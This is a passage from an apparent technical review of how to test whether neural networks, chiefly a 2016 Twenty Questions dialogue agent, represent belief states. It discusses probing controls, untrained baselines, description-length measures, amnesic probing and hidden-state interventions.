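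Jerpelea also averaged the internal vectors over all tokens in each of the eight states. Plotted along the two directions in which they varied most, the averages formed a ring with the states in the right order. Lingering memory could explain the ring, so it may not show how the network represents the states. Just after a change from state 2 to state 3, for example, the vectors still hold traces of state 2. The previous state is always a neighbour, so every average is pulled towards its neighbours, which is enough to produce a ring.

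When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change, the ring vanished from that plot. A fainter ring remained in another plane, where it accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 ways to order eight states around a circle, but it did not stand out in either control network.

The same thing could happen with the Twenty Questions agent. If it usually asks about professions right after gender, the average hidden state for "artist: yes" will contain traces of the preceding gender answers. Two slots could then look related inside the network only because the agent asks about them in succession.

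### Agents trained on reward keep what they need

All these networks learned to predict symbols, and almost any part of the belief may matter for some later symbol. The Twenty Questions agent instead learned from rewards. Lambrechts and colleagues studied agents that also learn from rewards, deep recurrent Q-networks with five types of recurrent cell, including the LSTM.

Lambrechts and colleagues measured the *mutual information* between hidden states and beliefs, which is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. It picks up curved relationships as well as straight ones, and it falls when a network discards how certain the belief is. In the earlier example with four equally common beliefs (5%, 25%, 75% and 95% sure of a yes), a network that stores the exact probability shares two bits with the belief, and one that stores only the likelier answer shares one bit. However,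 mutual information also counts trivial distinctions, so telling 75.0% from 75.1% can add as much as telling "yes" from "no". It is also hard to calculate, so they trained a separate neural network to estimate a lower bound on it.

One of their tasks was a T-shaped maze. A signal at the start shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember it along a corridor of 50 or 100 steps. The basic version has no uncertainty, so the belief always puts probability 1 on the true state, as it does for the number of guesses in Twenty Questions. With the shorter corridor, the belief contains 6.67 bits of information, and the best agents' hidden states shared about 6.5 of them. This shows that the agents remembered well, but it doesn't test whether their hidden states represent uncertainty.

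Their other tasks do involve uncertainty. In one version of the maze, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. In two other tasks, it climbs a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude, and in one of those it doesn't know which way it is facing. Mutual information rose during training in each case, and agents with more of it tended to earn more reward, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.60. Reward also rose during training, so the correlations don't show that one produces the other. The LSTM was among the weaker cells in the mazes and the harder mountain task, in both reward and mutual information.

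Lambrechts and colleagues also checked histories that the trained agent would not normally produce, by making it act partly or entirely at random. Mutual information still rose over training, though it was lower when the actions were more random.

Their most telling experiment added randomly drifting variables that had no effect on reward. The agent received noisy readings of these variables along with its useful observations, so an ideal observer would maintain a belief about them too. During training, the hidden states shared increasingly more information with the belief about the useful variables and less with the belief about the useless ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy in the maze.

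Full belief tracking is the wrong standard for an agent trained on reward, because training seems to remove the parts of the belief that don't affect its decisions. In an easy task, the agent may not even need to represent uncertainty. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* compares agents that have to decide when to stop collecting noisy observations and guess. An agent with a plain summary of its observations earned the most reward overall. One that also had an explicit measure of uncertainty did slightly better at the highest noise level, and it did best when the test was noisier than the training.

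In Twenty Questions, doubt about an answer is most useful when the agent fills in the slot. It is less useful afterwards, because the agent cannot change an old slot without asking the question again. The agent also cannot name a person of its own choosing, since a guess always comes from the list of people who fit the query hypothesis. Old doubts can still help it decide which question to ask or repeat, and when to guess, but a single number, the probability that the right person is still on the list, might be enough for much of this.

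An agent that stored little besides that number would score badly against the full belief over 100 people, yet play nearly as well as its actions allow. The experimenter should therefore score several targets separately: the belief about the latest answer, the beliefs about earlier ones, and the probability that the right person is still on the list. All three can be computed from the same 6,400 combinations. To test whether the missing information would improve play, one could train another agent with the same actions and the exact belief as an extra input. If it won little more than Hybrid-RL's 90.5% of games, storing more of the belief would have helped Hybrid-RL very little.

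## Controls that separate learned tracking from what any network would show

A close match between hidden states and exact beliefs does not show that training produced it. The belief depends only on the inputs the network has received, and even a recurrent network with random weights keeps traces of them. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the match such traces can explain.

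### Beliefs before and after training

Their networks received the same kinds of events as mice in earlier conditioning experiments. A mouse smells an odour and usually gets a drop of liquid as a reward between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. At each 200-millisecond time step, the network observes an odour, a reward or nothing. In Task 1 the reward always arrives. In Task 2 it does not arrive on 10% of trials, so a long wait after the odour leaves the animal unsure whether a reward is coming.

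Hennig and colleagues divided each task into 25 states, 14 for waiting for a reward and 11 for waiting for the next odour, so the exact belief is a list of 25 probabilities. In Task 2, the probability that a reward will still come starts at 90%. It falls to about 79% after two seconds without one, and to zero after 2.8 seconds.

Hennig and colleagues trained 12 recurrent networks on each task, with 50 units per network. They trained the networks only to predict future reward, without using beliefs in training. They then fitted a linear regression from the 50 units to the 25 probabilities and tested it on new trials.

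| Networks | $R^2$ in Task 1 | $R^2$ in Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| After training | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The standard errors are 0.02 or less, so the rise is real. It is also informative, because each network was trained to output a single number, not 25 of them. But about three-fifths of the final score was present before training, and an experimenter who tested only the trained networks would have attributed the whole score to training.

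The untrained networks do this well because the tasks are simple. In both, the belief depends only on which event came last and how long ago. In Task 1, the belief always puts probability 1 on a single state and amounts to a clock. A network whose activity fades gradually after each event already has a rough clock.

Hennig and colleagues also varied the number of units. Networks with only two units learned to predict reward about as well as a model that used the exact belief, but the regression recovered the belief from them much less well, so good predictions don't require hidden states that a linear map can turn into the belief. It is less clear whether the small networks lacked the information. A linear function of two numbers cannot cover the range of 25 probabilities, but two numbers could encode the last event and the time since then as a position on a curve.

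### Why a random network remembers

Engineers have long used the memory in random recurrent networks. In an *echo state network*, the recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only a linear readout of the hidden state. The network is named for how each input echoes through it for a while before dying away.

A network with two units shows why a linear readout can recover past inputs. Suppose the units receive the same input $x_t$ but retain different fractions of their old values:

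$$h^{(1)}_t = 0.5\,h^{(1)}_{t-1} + x_t \qquad\qquad h^{(2)}_t = 0.8\,h^{(2)}_{t-1} + x_t$$

If both units start at zero and receive two inputs, they end up holding $x_t + 0.5\,x_{t-1}$ and $x_t + 0.8\,x_{t-1}$. Those are two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is a pair of weighted sums:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{h^{(2)}_t - h^{(1)}_t}{0.3} \qquad\qquad x_t = \frac{8\,h^{(1)}_t - 5\,h^{(2)}_t}{3}$$

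Almost any two different fractions would work in place of 0.5 and 0.8. With 256 random units, a regression has far more sums to combine and can recover inputs from much further back. Real units are also nonlinear, so they hold nonlinear combinations of past inputs as well as the inputs themselves. A readout can then approximate complicated functions of the history, including beliefs.

Old inputs leave only faint traces, which the readout has to multiply by large weights. Before fitting their regressions, Hennig and colleagues therefore added noise to each unit, with a standard deviation 5% of the unit's own. Their main conclusions held at other noise levels.

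They then built echo state networks for Task 2 and varied only the *gain*, which scales the random recurrent weights and controls how long the effects of an input last. Over a range of gains, these networks predicted reward nearly as well as the fully trained ones. They could also decode both the beliefs and the true state from these networks, although training had not changed the recurrent weights.

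Trained and untrained networks differed in how long their activity lasted after an odour or a reward, which can be measured without a probe. Hennig and colleagues let a network settle, gave it one odour or one reward, and counted the steps until its activity returned to where it had started. An exact belief settles about 10 steps after a reward but takes longer after an odour, because a reward can arrive up to 14 steps later. Every trained network showed this difference and the untrained ones did not. The best echo state networks took about 200 steps to settle after either event.

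In Twenty Questions the person never changes, so the belief has no default value to return to. The experimenter could instead reuse the two games that differ only in "yes" and "Yes I think so", and check whether later evidence makes the difference between their hidden states fade. If the next reply is a plain "no" to "Is this person female?", an ideal player ends up almost equally sure in both games. In a network that tracks the belief, that reply should therefore bring the two hidden states closer together than a reply about the person's profession would. In a random network, the difference should fade at roughly the same rate after either reply.

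### Choosing an untrained baseline

The standard control is to repeat the whole test on a network with random weights, but the result depends on how the experimenter draws them. If an LSTM's forget gates start near 0.5, the cell state retains only 0.1% of an input after five questions, or ten steps, compared with about 35% if they start near 0.9. A baseline that retains little is too easy to beat, so it makes sense to try several settings and report the strongest baseline.

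Published results with untrained networks vary widely. Riechers and colleagues got poor fits from random networks. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tested 15 small trained transformers whose predictions came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible. Linear probes on these transformers recovered the exact beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.93 on easy sequences, 0.85 on medium ones and 0.78 on hard ones, but they did not reliably outperform probes on an untrained transformer.

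The same experiment included a probe that received only the last four symbols. It recovered the beliefs at least as well as the probes on the trained networks did, and its lead was largest on the medium and hard sequences. Recent symbols apparently nearly determined the belief, which would explain why an untrained transformer did so well. Scores this high are evidence of learned tracking only if the belief depends on information that a random network loses.

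A random network also differs from a trained one in every respect at once. Jerpelea therefore added trained controls, one of which learned from text with no planted variable.

### Shuffled labels

A control that takes less compute keeps the trained network and shuffles the targets. For the guess count, the experimenter would pair each hidden state with the count from another randomly chosen sample, then fit and test the regression as before. The score should drop to about zero or slightly below. If it doesn't, the test data are leaking into the training data or the scoring is faulty.

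Beating a baseline shuffled across the whole sample is weak evidence of learned tracking. The shuffle destroys every relationship between hidden states and targets, so a turn counter or the traces of past input in an untrained network would also beat it.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two stricter controls. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will work when the experimenters copy it into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

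Each score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 main probes beat the control that shuffled labels within positions, so position cannot account for their results. The average lead over this control was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. A perfect probe would lead a coin toss by 0.5.

In Twenty Questions, the same idea works better with whole games than with single turns, because a game's turns are not independent. The experimenter would pair the hidden states of one game with the guess counts of another, turn by turn. A regression could then use the turn number but nothing else about the game. The $R^2$ after this swap would estimate how much of the 0.77 came from the turn number.

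### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise the tag for each word.

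They called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task, but it can also learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units barely lowers its accuracy and removes much of that ability. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help.

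Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and its second scored 96.6%, but the second layer was more selective (31.4 points, compared with 26.0 for the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

The experimenter could give each of the roughly 1,200 expressions in the simulator a random meaning and train a probe to predict it from the dialogue agent's hidden state after the reply. If the probe predicted the random meanings almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones would show little more than that the hidden state identifies the wording. A similar control for the guess count would be to pick a few questions at random and count how often the agent had asked any of them. This count is just as easy to compute from the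 input but has no special role in the game. If the probe scored much higher on the guess count, after allowing for turn number and variance, that would suggest training had led the agent to store the guess count specifically.

High accuracy on a control task can come from the vectors rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt to the language model. It reached 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity assumes that the vectors contain no information about the random labels, but they encode the word's identity, which determines its label.

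A linear probe may be just as selective on an untrained network as on a trained one, so selectivity does not show whether the network learned anything. The selectivity control therefore supplements the untrained baseline but cannot replace it.

### How much work the probe does

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure a probe's effort as well as its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels and must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In one version of the scheme, she sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on. The total cost is

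$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i} \log_2 p_{i}(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{hidden states})$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. For a slot with four possible values, an uncompressed label costs 2 bits. Once the probe gives the right value a probability of 0.9, a label costs only 0.15 bits. The total is therefore small if the probe learns the pattern from a few examples, and large if it needs most of the data to get there.

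Voita and Titov used a large nonlinear probe to repeat Hewitt and Liang's comparison. The word embeddings in the table come from ELMo's lowest layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence.

| Vectors | Tags | Accuracy | Cost, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | real | 93.7% | 173 |
| Word embeddings | random | 96.3% | 302 |
| First LSTM layer | real | 97.5% | 96 |
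| First LSTM layer | random | 91.9% | 515 |

On the embeddings, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the random tags require almost twice as many bits. The number of bits also helps with untrained networks. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above the embeddings with random ones, accuracy on a larger set of sentences fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the number of bits rose by about half, from 192,000 to 294,000.

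The experimenter could make a similar comparison with the agent's hidden states by fitting the guess-count regression to 10 games, then 20, then 50, and so on, for both a trained and an untrained network. If training had given the count its own clear direction in the hidden states, a few games should be enough to find it. The regression might eventually reach the same score on the untrained network, but only with enough data to set many weights precisely.

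Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against preferring simple probes. They say the most accurate probe is best for measuring how much information a vector carries, because weaker probes underestimate it. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

Their argument leads somewhere awkward for probing in general. A hidden state $h$ can hold no more about the belief $b$ than the history does. But if every history leads to a different hidden state, even by the tiniest amount, then the hidden state identifies the history and nothing is lost either:

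$$I(b; h) = I(b; \text{history}) = H(b)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(b)$ is the total information in the belief. The equation holds for an untrained LSTM as well as for a trained one, and the hidden state of nearly any network contains the belief in this sense.

This result depends on exact real numbers. With noise like that in Hennig and colleagues' experiments, a random network loses information about the distant past, and training can change how much survives. The Twenty Questions agent can use only the information that its own heads can extract, so a reasonable upper limit on the probe's size is about the size of one of those heads. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that research should concentrate on how easily information can be extracted, but they leave open how to measure this. One way is to use Voita and Titov's description length, which is measured in bits.

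### The dialogue record as a baseline

The belief is a function of the dialogue record, so the experimenter can fit a probe to the record itself, as Sobotka and colleagues did with their prompts. If this probe predicts the belief as well as a probe on the hidden states, as the four-symbol probe in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* did, there is no evidence that the network computed anything beyond storing its input.

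Pimentel and colleagues made a similar comparison for grammar. They estimated how much information the language model BERT's vectors contain about parts of speech and compared this with fixed word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence. The estimate was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. For relations between pairs of words, where context matters more, it was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%. The probes had too little data to extract all the information, so some part-of-speech estimates were lower for BERT than for the word vectors, even though BERT's vectors cannot in theory contain less.

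The baseline's strength depends on how the record is encoded for the probe. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* that the best prediction of the next symbol from a hidden Markov model is a linear function of the recent symbols if every possible sequence of them has its own feature. With three symbols and a window of eight, this requires 6,561 features. A linear probe on these features is a lookup table, so it can represent any function of those eight symbols.

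They also trained a small transformer on output from a machine with three hidden states and three symbols. It seems to have learned something much simpler. Its attention layer collected the recent symbols, and its output weights almost matched those of the best predictor that uses a weighted sum of the last eight symbols. Such a network does not need to update a belief from step to step, but a probe for the belief might still score well on it because recent symbols reveal much of the belief.

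Twenty Questions has far too many possible combinations of replies for a lookup table. A more practical record would have one feature for each pairing of a question with a bigram in the reply, but that still makes thousands of features, and a probe fitted to 500 games would overfit them. The hidden state might then support better predictions simply because it has only 256 numbers. Generating more games with the simulator removes most of this problem. An untrained LSTM provides a second comparison, in which the probe has the same number of inputs.

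The query hypothesis is an even simpler baseline. Hybrid-RL's "yes" and "no" entries were nearly always right, so a probe that received only the hypothesis would predict most of the true state. If a probe of the hidden state predicted the exact belief any better than this baseline, that would be good evidence that the hidden state preserves uncertainty, which the hypothesis cannot record.

### Improvement over training as evidence

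Zhao and Eskenazi did not test an untrained network, but their early checkpoint partly makes up for this. The architecture was the same after 20,000 steps as after 100,000, so if the architecture alone could produce the later $R^2$ of 0.77, the earlier score should have been high too.

Each checkpoint played its own games, which can change both the variance of the guess count and the chance level of the retrieval error. In the extreme case, the three reported values of $R^2$ could arise even if the typical error stayed at exactly one guess throughout training, provided the variance of the count grew from 1.05 to 2.04 and then to 4.35. Such a steep rise is perhaps unlikely, but the reported scores do not rule it out.

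The experimenter can solve this problem by replaying the same games through every checkpoint. A checkpoint's hidden state depends only on the inputs so far, so the experimenter can feed in the recorded actions, replies and database counts, and ignore the actions the network would have taken. The targets, their variance, the chance error and the exact beliefs are then the same for every checkpoint. The experimenter fits a new probe for each checkpoint, and can also run an untrained network through the same games.

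A set of games may favour the checkpoint that played it, since an early network rarely produces the situations that a later one does. A fairer design would record games from an untrained network and from each of the three checkpoints, then replay all four sets through all four networks. That gives 16 scores, three of which correspond to the 2016 results. If the later checkpoints do better on every set, the improvement comes from the network rather than from the games.

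Lambrechts and colleagues avoided part of the problem by including useless variables that drifted randomly regardless of what the agent did. A change in behaviour therefore cannot explain why the hidden states lost information about these variables, and a general improvement in memory would have increased that information.

Even on fixed data, a probe's score may not keep rising. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to predict the moves of agents that walk through a grid to a series of coloured squares, without giving the transformers the agents' goals. They then ran recorded walks through copies saved after 16,000 to 256,000 training steps and fitted linear probes for the agent's current goal. Accuracy jumped from about 30% to about 50% halfway up the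 network. Guessing among the four possible goals would give about 25%, and even an ideal observer would be unsure of the goal until the agent's path revealed it.

Near the output, however, the probes did worse on transformers trained for more than 100,000 steps. These transformers still seem to track the goals, since longer training generally made it easier to steer them towards a chosen goal from the middle layers. Information that isn't directly relevant to the next output may have disappeared before the last layer, as in Shai and colleagues' transformers. A probe's score can therefore fall even as the network learns better, and a change in the games can raise it. The 2016 network has only one recurrent layer, but its training also rewards useful outputs, in this case Q-values, whether or not a linear probe can read its hidden state.

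Differences between training runs also matter. Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks per task and Kobayashi and colleagues averaged over 10, whereas Zhao and Eskenazi report one score per checkpoint. The table lists the controls Zhao and Eskenazi ran and those their study lacked.

| Control | What it rules out | In the 2016 study? |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out samples | a regression that fits only its training data | yes, though with no reported separation by game |
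| Penalty on the weights | reliance on large, delicate weights | yes, at one unreported strength |
| Earlier checkpoints | an effect of the architecture alone | yes, but each on its own games |
| Fixed games replayed through every checkpoint | changes in the games | no |
| Untrained network | echoes of past inputs | no |
| Labels shuffled across all samples | leaks and scoring errors | no |
| Labels swapped between games at the same turn | a turn counter | no |
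| Control task | a probe that memorises | no, though a linear probe limits the risk |
| Cost in bits, or score by number of games | a pattern that takes great effort to extract | no |
| Probe on the dialogue record or query hypothesis | storage of the input without further computation | no |
| Chance level for retrieval | agreement between unrelated samples | no |
| Several training runs | a lucky or unlucky run | none reported |

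## Testing whether the network acts on the information

Even if Hybrid-RL passed all these controls, it might not use the information when choosing a question. A probe shows what an experimenter can extract from the hidden state, but the agent's output layers may extract something else.

### Information the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTM-based networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They fitted probes for tense to the networks' sentence vectors, using new sentences in both tenses. The probes were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for networks trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

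Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

Ravichander and colleagues found the same thing in an artificial task, where a network had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random places in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but probes could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but kept less information about the "c". The Twenty Questions agent has 256 units, which leaves plenty of room for details that never affect its play, such as whether a user said "yeah" or "uh-huh".

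### Conditions for a representation

The user's answers are more useful to the agent than a stray "c", but Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a system can hold useful information in a convenient format without using it. A linear probe tests whether the information is present in that format. To find out whether the system uses it, an experimenter has to change the information and observe what happens. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise suggests combining probes with interventions.

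*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for saying that a network's internal vectors represent a property: the vectors carry information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the vectors can misrepresent the property.

The last condition is needed because information alone cannot misrepresent anything. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person whose glasses flip the image, so that they reach left for an object on the right. Their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as before, but it misrepresents where the object is. Similarly, a dialogue agent that took every "yes" as a "no" and every "no" as a "yes" would lose nearly every game. Its retrieval error could still be as low as that of an agent that understood the replies, and a probe would learn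 the reversed code.

Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the encoded property where the network fails and checking whether its output improves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar conditions on information and use but rejects this one, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support good performance. For example, an agent that overestimated its certainty about every answer might still rank its questions correctly. Correcting those estimates would then change nothing, although the agent does use them.

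A belief state also has to represent uncertainty. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) lists four criteria that neuroscientists use to judge whether neural activity does this: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. In Twenty Questions, a signal for uncertainty should follow the evidence rather than the wording. It should be the same whether the uncertainty comes from one hedged reply or from several that partly conflict, and it should affect what the agent does.

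### Editing the hidden state along a probe's direction

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) edited the state of an LSTM that predicts the next word of a sentence. To choose between "suggests" and "suggest", the network has to retain whether the subject was singular or plural, often with other nouns in between that could cause an error. The researchers trained linear probes to predict this from the network's hidden states and memory cells. They then ran the network as far as the subject, adjusted both vectors so that the probes' outputs moved towards the correct answer, and let it continue.

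If the probe is a logistic classifier that gives "plural" a probability $p$, the adjustment is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

where $w$ is the vector of the probe's weights, $y$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Giulianelli and colleagues used $\eta = 0.5$. If the subject is singular but the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, the edit moves the hidden state by $-0.4w$.

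The network then chose the correct verb form in 85.4% of ordinary sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of nonsense sentences, up from 70.7%. The test set was small, and the gains were three more correct answers out of 41 ordinary sentences and 18 more out of 369 nonsense sentences. Still, random damage would be more likely to lower the network's accuracy than to raise it. The probabilities of the other words hardly changed, so the edit seems to have been fairly specific.

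Larger edits can put a network into states that never occur in real games. Suppose two entries of the hidden state are always nearly equal in real games, and a probe uses only one of them. Changing that entry from −0.5 to 0.5 produces the pair (0.5, −0.5), which the output layers were not trained to handle. The agent might then change its question only because the edit disrupted the network. An edit can even push an entry above 1, a value that an LSTM's hidden state cannot reach.

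An edit can also change other information that shares the same direction. Harding suggests fitting probes for that information and penalising any edit that changes the probes' predictions.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property altogether and measured how much worse the network performed. They used BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and removed each property from its final vectors as follows:

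1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Subtract the part of each vector that lies along the probe's directions.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does appreciably better than guessing the most common value.
4. Use the remaining vectors to predict words, and compare the accuracy with the original 94%.

Since any removal might do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions.

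| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase quite well, but removing that information from BERT did not reduce its accuracy at predicting words. Accuracy was very high in this test because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When they hid the word, removing the information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

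The last row shows that removal can also mislead in the other direction. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, and removing 738 directions ruins them even if the directions are random. When the experimenters gave the correct grammatical relations back to the network and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, because the procedure had removed a lot of other information too.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the repeated probes with more precise ways of removing a property. For a property with two values, removing the direction that connects the average vectors of the two groups is enough to prevent any linear probe from doing better than a constant guess.

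A nonlinear probe may still recover an answer that the experimenter has hidden from linear probes. The Twenty Questions agent has nonlinear output heads, so it could also keep using that answer. If the agent played as well as before, that would be only weak evidence that it did not need the answer.

### Swapping states between runs

Another method is to copy internal vectors from one run into another. If we replace the agent's hidden state in a game about a man with its hidden state from a game about a woman, the agent should continue as though it were in the game about the woman. But this also transfers the turn number, the guess count and all the other answers. Harding notes that even when two inputs differ in only one property, the network may represent the other properties differently, or may represent that property incorrectly in the run that supplies the vector.

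Dai and colleagues used three increasingly specific swaps on Qwen-3-1.7B, a language model with 28 layers and internal vectors of 2,048 numbers. They prompted it with symbols from hidden Markov models and fitted probes for the exact belief. For 1,024 pairs of sequences with different most probable states, they then tried to make the model continue one sequence as if it had read the other. They replaced the whole vector at the current position, or only its part in the eight directions along which the vectors varied most, or made the smallest change that gave the probe the desired output. For a probe with a single output $r = w_0 + w^\top h$, that smallest change is

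$$\Delta h = \frac{r_{\text{target}} - r}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

In the harder of the two main settings, the symbols were noisy and the hidden state changed slowly, so the model had to combine evidence from many symbols. Probes recovered the belief well from the first three layers, but even replacing the whole vector in those layers did not redirect the prediction. In late layers, all three swaps redirected it, including the one restricted to eight directions.

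Later computation therefore did not use the information that could be decoded from the early layers. Later layers can collect the history again from positions that the experimenters did not change. When the experimenters instead replaced the vectors at the preceding four to six positions and left the current one unchanged, the prediction often transferred.

Probes could also recover the prediction that follows from the latest symbol alone, but changing it had almost no effect in the noisy setting. Edits based on a weighted sum of the last four symbols had a stronger effect. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model approximates the belief from a limited window of recent symbols. A successful edit along a probe's "belief" direction therefore does not by itself show that a network tracks the exact belief, because an approximation will usually lie in much the same direction.

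They found a starker case in OLMo-2-1B, another language model, which predicted the sequences less well. Probes for the exact belief also scored highly on its vectors, but replacing the vectors entirely did not steer its predictions.

### A language-model agent that was hard to steer

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before the agent began to reason, probes predicted with 100% accuracy whether it had the key, and their top prediction for its location was within one cell of the truth 95.5% of the time. The agent still made poor moves. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the direction was blocked.

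Their *belief-action gap* measures how much value an action $a$ loses compared with the best action for the decoded belief $q$:

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a') \;-\; \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a)$$

Here $g(s,a)$ is the value to the agent of the position reached by taking action $a$ in state $s$. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. Reasoning apparently brought the agent's actions closer to the best ones given its beliefs about the grid.

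This result depends heavily on the values $g$, which Okcu and colleagues inferred from the agent's own moves. The agent had four moves to choose from, and the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

They then edited the vectors for the last 12 tokens of reasoning. A probe predicted from these vectors how decided the agent was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on the length of the reasoning. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended action.

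| Edit | Intended action chosen |
|---|---|
| Push along a direction associated with the action | 3.6% |
| Push of equal size in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replace a few directions with those from another run | 0% |
| Replace all the vectors for the 12 tokens | 20.8% |

Editing the text worked much better. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent always switched to that choice when it had originally given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases.

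The failed edits do not show that the agent ignores its beliefs about the grid. The probe at the edited position predicted how decided the agent was, not where it thought it was or which way it wanted to go. The model also still had access to the rest of the reasoning, typically more than a thousand tokens. And the experimenters had no edit already known to work on this model, so the failures might reflect the edits they chose.

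### Changing one answer in the Twenty Questions agent

The 2016 agent is easier to test because it has no access to earlier vectors. Its network carries all its information about the game in one hidden state and one memory cell. The query hypothesis is stored outside the network, and the only information the network receives about it is the number of people who fit it.

That number could still give the answer away. If 60 of 100 people are men, a game with "male: yes" and a game with "male: no" produce different counts, and an edit that changed only the answer would leave the agent with a combination it had never seen. The experimenter should therefore choose a point where the remaining people divide evenly, such as 20 men and 20 women, and proceed as follows:

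1. Run two games that are identical except that the user answers "yes" to "Is this person male?" in game A and "no" in game B. Continue both with the same few questions, replies and counts.
2. Record the next question the agent chooses in each game, and keep the pairs where the choices differ.
3. Go back to game A and change the encoded answer from "yes" to "no", leaving the rest of the memory as it was.
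4. Let the network continue, and check whether it chooses the question from game B.

To make the edit, the experimenter can average the difference between the memory cells over many other such pairs and add it to the cell in game A one step before the choice. The experimenter should then recalculate the hidden state from the edited cell, which keeps the hidden state's entries between −1 and 1. Editing the hidden state alone would leave the old answer in the cell, and the network could copy it back into the hidden state at the next step.

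Copying the whole hidden state from game B at the moment of choice would not test whether the network acts on the information. The output head's only input is the hidden state, so it would choose the same question as in game B, whatever that state encodes.

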